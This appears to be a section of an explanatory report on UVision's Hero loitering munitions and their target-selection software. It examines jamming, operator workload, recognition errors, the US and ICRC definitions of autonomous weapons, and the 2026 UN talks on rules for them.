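### Additions in autumn 2026

In September 2026, UVision and the Estonian company LendurAI announced an agreement under which LendurAI will write functions based on its Neocortex software and UVision will integrate them. CPM Defence Network's *Uvision integriert KI-gestützte Autonomie in UxV* (2026) lists the aims as operator support, more robust navigation, resilience and effectiveness in complex environments. "Operator support" could include recognising targets, but the companies have not said so. According to Israel National News, they also have not disclosed which munition will get the software, or how many.

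In October, at an exhibition in Washington, UVision demonstrated CORTEX working with IRIS, an airborne surveillance sensor from Wayland Autonomy. The Jerusalem Post's *UVision moves beyond loitering munitions with sensor-to-strike network* reports that IRIS watches a wide area and generates targets on board, even without GPS. Software on one aircraft can now generate a target, which CORTEX ranks before it goes to a Hero. UVision promoted the combination for guarding long borders, with launchers spaced along them, but has not announced a customer for it.

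UVision still says that people decide whether to attack. It last said so on 17 November 2026, when it presented a concept for launching the Hero-120 from utility helicopters. In CPM Defence Network's *Uvision betont Rolle der luftgestützten HERO-120* (2026), Gozali says that part of the concept's value is human control and the ability to observe and reassess an engagement. The helicopter crew can also hand the munition over to troops on the ground, as UVision's American subsidiary demonstrated in 2023. Those troops may know the area better than the crew, but they have to assess the target for themselves in the time left.

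### Why jamming favours autonomy

Human approval needs a working datalink, which an enemy can jam, and geometry favours the jammer. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if both transmitters have a clear line of sight and similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to signal at the munition is:

J/S = (P_J / P_O) × (d_O / d_J)²

Here P_J and P_O are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and d_J and d_O are their distances from the munition. If both transmit at equal power, with the operator 40 km away and the jammer 2 km away, the jamming arrives 400 times stronger than the command. This ratio grows as the munition approaches a defended target, just when the operator might want to call off the attack. The Hero-30's datalink hops between frequencies, according to Janes (2020), which forces a jammer to spread its power across them or follow the signal from one to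 the next. Encryption stops an enemy from reading or forging commands but doesn't prevent jamming.

If the link fails after lock-on, the tracker can in principle finish an attack that a person has already authorised. If the link fails earlier, the munition can circle and wait or turn back, but either way the enemy has stopped the attack. A munition that chooses its own target can still attack without the link. TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* adds that such a weapon need not transmit, so the enemy has no signal to help detect it or locate its operator. Relay aircraft and satellite links can preserve human control over longer distances, but they add cost and more points of failure.

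GPS jamming is a separate problem, and solving it does not require giving up human approval. The Hero-400 brochure advertises scene matching, which compares the camera's view with stored images to work out where the munition is, and LendurAI's work on navigation may serve the same purpose. A person can still choose what the munition attacks, so an announcement about "autonomy" in a jammed environment may concern only navigation.

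### One operator with many munitions

With the basic Hero, one operator can watch one munition's video for its whole flight. Itzik Huber of UVision told The Jerusalem Post that one soldier can now strike several targets. The 2024 launcher holds 21 Hero-120s, each with about an hour's endurance. If one operator supervised all 21 and each requested a single approval, at even intervals, the operator would have just under three minutes per decision.

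The requests might well arrive close together, because UVision advertises launching in waves to overwhelm defences. Seven requests in one minute would leave less than nine seconds for each, and rejected proposals would take up time too. UVision has not said that one person would control the full load, so these figures describe a demanding case.

UVision says CORTEX reduces the operator's mental burden and shifts the operator to supervising the mission as a whole. Army Technology repeats a similar claim about the Omnisys software, along with the claim that it leaves less room for operator error. These claims are plausible for planning routes and flying the aircraft, and an operator freed from those tasks could examine each target more carefully.

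Whether that happens depends on what the army does with the time saved. If it gives each operator more munitions, as Huber's remark suggests, the attention per target may fall even though the work feels easier. UVision's representatives told Massa that users learn basic mission management within hours and become fully proficient within days. That suggests a simple interface, but it doesn't show how well users spot a wrong proposal. A useful trial would mix wrong proposals with correct ones and count how many wrong ones operators approve when they supervise one, five or twenty munitions, but UVision has not published one.

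UVision has not published recognition error rates for the munitions' optional software or for CORTEX. Its brochures give an accuracy of less than a metre, but that figure does not measure recognition, because a munition can hit the wrong vehicle accurately.

Even a low error rate can produce many false proposals when real targets are rare. Suppose the software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks. If it finds 90% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for tanks, it proposes 18 real tanks and about 20 other vehicles, so more than half of its proposals are wrong. A stricter confidence threshold might cut the false alarm rate to 0.2% while finding only 70% of the tanks. The software would then propose 14 real tanks and about two other vehicles, and miss six tanks.

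TWZ expects an army in a desperate war to set such thresholds to allow more mistakes than one under pressure to protect civilians. A single published error rate would not apply everywhere, because UVision trains CORTEX's models for each theatre on the local terrain, weather and enemy equipment. The fair comparison is with human operators, who also misidentify vehicles and, as TWZ points out, may be less reliable than the software. UVision has not published operators' error rate with the basic Hero either.

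## Whether the Hero is an autonomous weapon, and the rules under negotiation

Two definitions matter most in deciding whether the Hero is an autonomous weapon. The American definition governs what UVision's largest customer may develop and field. Many governments in the UN talks use something close to the definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. Both definitions depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, so a munition can fly itself and steer its own dive without meeting either.

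### The American and Red Cross definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack.

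Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the new text, Scharre (2023) considers the definition of a specific target group the new text's most significant clarification. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must also check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review unless it also has a mode in which it is intended to work autonomously.

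On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September. The January 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, sensor readings trigger the attack when they match a "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC (2026) adds that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

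The ICRC's definition covers mines and "certain" loitering munitions. It leaves out weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined. The 2025 paper also excludes software that helps people decide.

### Four uses of a Hero

Neither the Pentagon nor the ICRC appears to have published a classification of the Hero. The table applies each text's wording to four cases, the last of which is hypothetical.

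| Use of the Hero | US directive | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| It flies to the coordinates of a target that an operator entered | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| It locks onto a moving vehicle that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| It attacks a target that software proposed and a person approved | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| It attacks whatever its software recognises as a target | Autonomous | Autonomous |

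When the target is entered as coordinates, nothing the munition senses there triggers the attack. If a bus stops at that spot after launch, the munition will hit it unless someone is watching the video and calls off the attack. A weapon can therefore fall outside both definitions and still give people little control at the moment of impact. If the coordinates mark only a search area and the software chooses what to attack there, this is the fourth case.

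The lock-on case is the clearest, because both texts mention it. The classification holds even if the datalink fails during the dive. The operator can then no longer call off the attack, but a person has already chosen the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis of the directive, gives the example of early versions of the American Switchblade 600, which could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the connection.

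The third case is the one UVision describes for CORTEX, its mission-management software. The US directive expressly lets software cue targets to an operator. The ICRC says people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, whatever technical tasks a machine performs. Neither definition sets a minimum time for a person to examine a target. The US directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives them feedback on the system's status, but a map with a tank symbol on it might meet that requirement.

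CSIS would treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. For UVision, that would mean assessing the sensor, CORTEX, the launcher and the munition together. Human approval might still keep the combination semi-autonomous, but testers would have a reason to measure how often the software proposes the wrong target as well as how accurately the Hero dives.

In the fourth case, the weapon is still autonomous under both definitions even if an operator watches and can stop it (a "human on the loop"). The Pentagon calls this an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The ICRC likewise observes that people already supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time. Letting an operator call off an attack therefore does not take the Hero out of the category, but requiring an operator to approve each target does. This distinction matters for UVision's 2024 multiple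 launcher, whose announcement mentioned aborting a mission but not approving each attack.

### Where the definitions part

The two definitions differ when a person approves a group of targets and the software selects one. If an operator authorises an attack on a particular column of tanks and the Hero selects which tank to hit, the weapon would be semi-autonomous under the US directive, because the operator selected a specific group. Under the ICRC's definition it is probably autonomous, because a match between sensor data and a target profile determines which vehicle the munition destroys, though the ICRC could instead treat the whole column as a pre-defined target.

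Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks in the area.

A shorter flight reduces the problem but does not remove it. During a Hero's six-minute flight, a column of tanks moving at 30 km/h can get up to 3 km from where the operator saw it. Other vehicles may be nearby by then.

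The texts also differ on unused capabilities. The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "can" do, but the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what their modes are "intended" to do. The exemption would not apply if a customer could select a mode in which CORTEX needs no approval, but it probably would if such a mode were only technically possible and the Army never intended to use it. The ICRC counts weapons with autonomous modes as autonomous weapons and does not mention intention.

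### Do loitering munitions need control after launch?

Nearly all of the work of a basic Hero's operator comes after launch, when they search the video, select a target, lock on and decide whether to continue. According to the 2022 Hero-30 brochure, an attack requires manual control. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2024) describes loitering munitions as typically needing no human control after launch, which fits the basic Hero poorly. A Hero flying to entered coordinates fits that description better, but a person has chosen its target too.

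The claim fits some other weapons better. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s. It also cites the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. But operators of the Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius drones reportedly still decide whether to attack. The claim would be accurate if it said "some loitering munitions" instead of "typically".

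### Bode and Watts's argument

Bode and Watts, who also compiled the catalogue of 24 munitions, make a more careful argument in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). They are concerned that human control can weaken while a person remains formally in charge, so their argument also applies to weapons that neither definition counts as autonomous.

One concern is that operators may approve strikes without really judging the target, because the picture is poor, they have only a few seconds, or they have learned that the software is usually right. Manufacturers answer that loitering munitions give operators more information than older weapons do. A mortar crew often fires at a position it cannot see and cannot call the shell back, while a Hero operator has live video and can call off the attack.

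This is a good answer for one operator with one munition, but a weaker one if the operator supervises many. The wave-off helps only if the operator notices a mistake in the last 20 seconds or so. There is also a plausible risk that operators approve targets as a formality, but UVision has not published how often Hero operators reject a target or abort an attack, so there is no direct evidence for or against this in the Hero's case.

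Bode and Watts also assume that a weapon may have capabilities its users choose not to use. Just Security likewise says that some weapons could operate autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. For example, Anduril marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target.

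Armed forces can reply that a restraint is real even if it exists only in written rules. Scharre notes that the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defences have long had modes with different levels of autonomy. The directive also requires a senior review when a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous, unless the new version is exempt.

The premise is weak for a Hero with only a video tracker and stronger for CORTEX, where human approval is a setting. Policies can also change faster than hardware. The US deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Arms Control Association reports that a 2026 order on "any lawful use" of vendors' AI models implied that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints. Other buyers of the Hero may have no comparable review.

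The last premise is that using these weapons against people in towns puts more at risk. According to the ICRC, armed forces now generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Rheinmetall lists people among the Hero-30's intended targets. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but whether it is lawful to attack a person depends on what that person is doing. A fighter who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected, and someone carrying a rifle may be a civilian. An operator watching video can misjudge this, and image-recognition software has even less context.

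Manufacturers argue that small, accurate warheads can help spare civilians, and that so can waiting until late in the flight to decide whether to attack, which Yair Naveh of UVision described in 2015. The Hero-30's warhead weighs half a kilogram, while a standard 155 mm artillery shell contains several kilograms of explosive. If the operator has identified the right person, the smaller blast is safer for everyone nearby.

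A smaller blast does not help if the operator has identified the wrong person. It may also lead commanders to approve strikes in streets where they would never have used artillery, so the number of strikes could rise even if each one becomes safer. Determining which effect is larger would require records of actual strikes, and the public reports of the Hero in combat do not identify the targets.

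The argument supports rules on how armies use loitering munitions more than it supports a ban on the Hero as UVision describes it. Bode and Watts want states to preserve direct, real-time human assessment of targets. UVision says the Hero already works this way, so the disagreement is largely about whether the company's assurance is enough.

### The Kargu-2 and the value of marketing

STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2, changed its description of the weapon after the UN panel's 2021 report on Libya, which shows why a manufacturer's description is weak evidence. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, quotes a description of weapons that could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The same passage calls this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

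The description could also fit a munition locked onto a vehicle that an operator chose, since it too can finish its attack without a connection. However, the word "find" suggests that the weapon searched for its own targets. Just Security reports that some analysts considered the Kargu-2 fully autonomous in Libya and that STM disputes this.

STM may have exaggerated the weapon's autonomy when that helped sales, played it down when it became an embarrassment, or used "autonomous" loosely to mean flight and tracking. The change of wording does not show which. Claims about the Hero need the same caution. The wording of UVision's 2024 launcher announcement does not prove that the Hero attacks without approval, and Rheinmetall's promise of a man in the loop does not prove that every customer's software will require one.

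Government records would be better evidence. The US directive calls for officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review, both before formal development and before fielding. If the Army and Special Operations Command followed that procedure for the Hero-120, they should have a document that could show which modes they considered. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have urged the United States to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and to limit waivers.

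### The Geneva talks

The main forum for international rules on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed the subject for 13 years. They make decisions by consensus, so a single government can block one.

About 100 countries want legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to Reuters in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Israel is UVision's home country, and the United States is the company's largest customer. In earlier rounds of talks, Israel and Russia argued that the existing law of war is sufficient.

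The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some U.S. military leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The ICRC also wants binding rules, and since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36 argued before an earlier CCW conference that willing states should start negotiations elsewhere if the convention did not. Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control", but Just Security considers that phrase as ambiguous as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US mission to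 the UN said in 2016 that the US wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft them. Their content is undecided, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that they could be legally binding or optional. Negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing, but the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), described the effort to establish rules as having "run aground".

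The experts can work from an earlier draft, which diplomats call the rolling text. Its 2025 version describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and attack it, without an operator intervening in those tasks. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that wording, the rules would probably cover the fourth use of the Hero but not the first three.

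Group approval would remain a difficult case. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* describes the weapons under discussion as weapons that need no separate human authorisation for each attack. If the final text followed that description, Heros might count as autonomous weapons when an operator approved a whole wave with one swipe.

No government appears to have named the Hero publicly in the talks. A treaty could still affect UVision through its customers. European buyers that joined the treaty might insist on software that prevents the weapon from attacking without human approval, even if Israel and the United States stayed out. Checking compliance would be hard, because a Hero could look identical from the outside whether or not it required approval. Inspectors would have to examine the software or watch a test.
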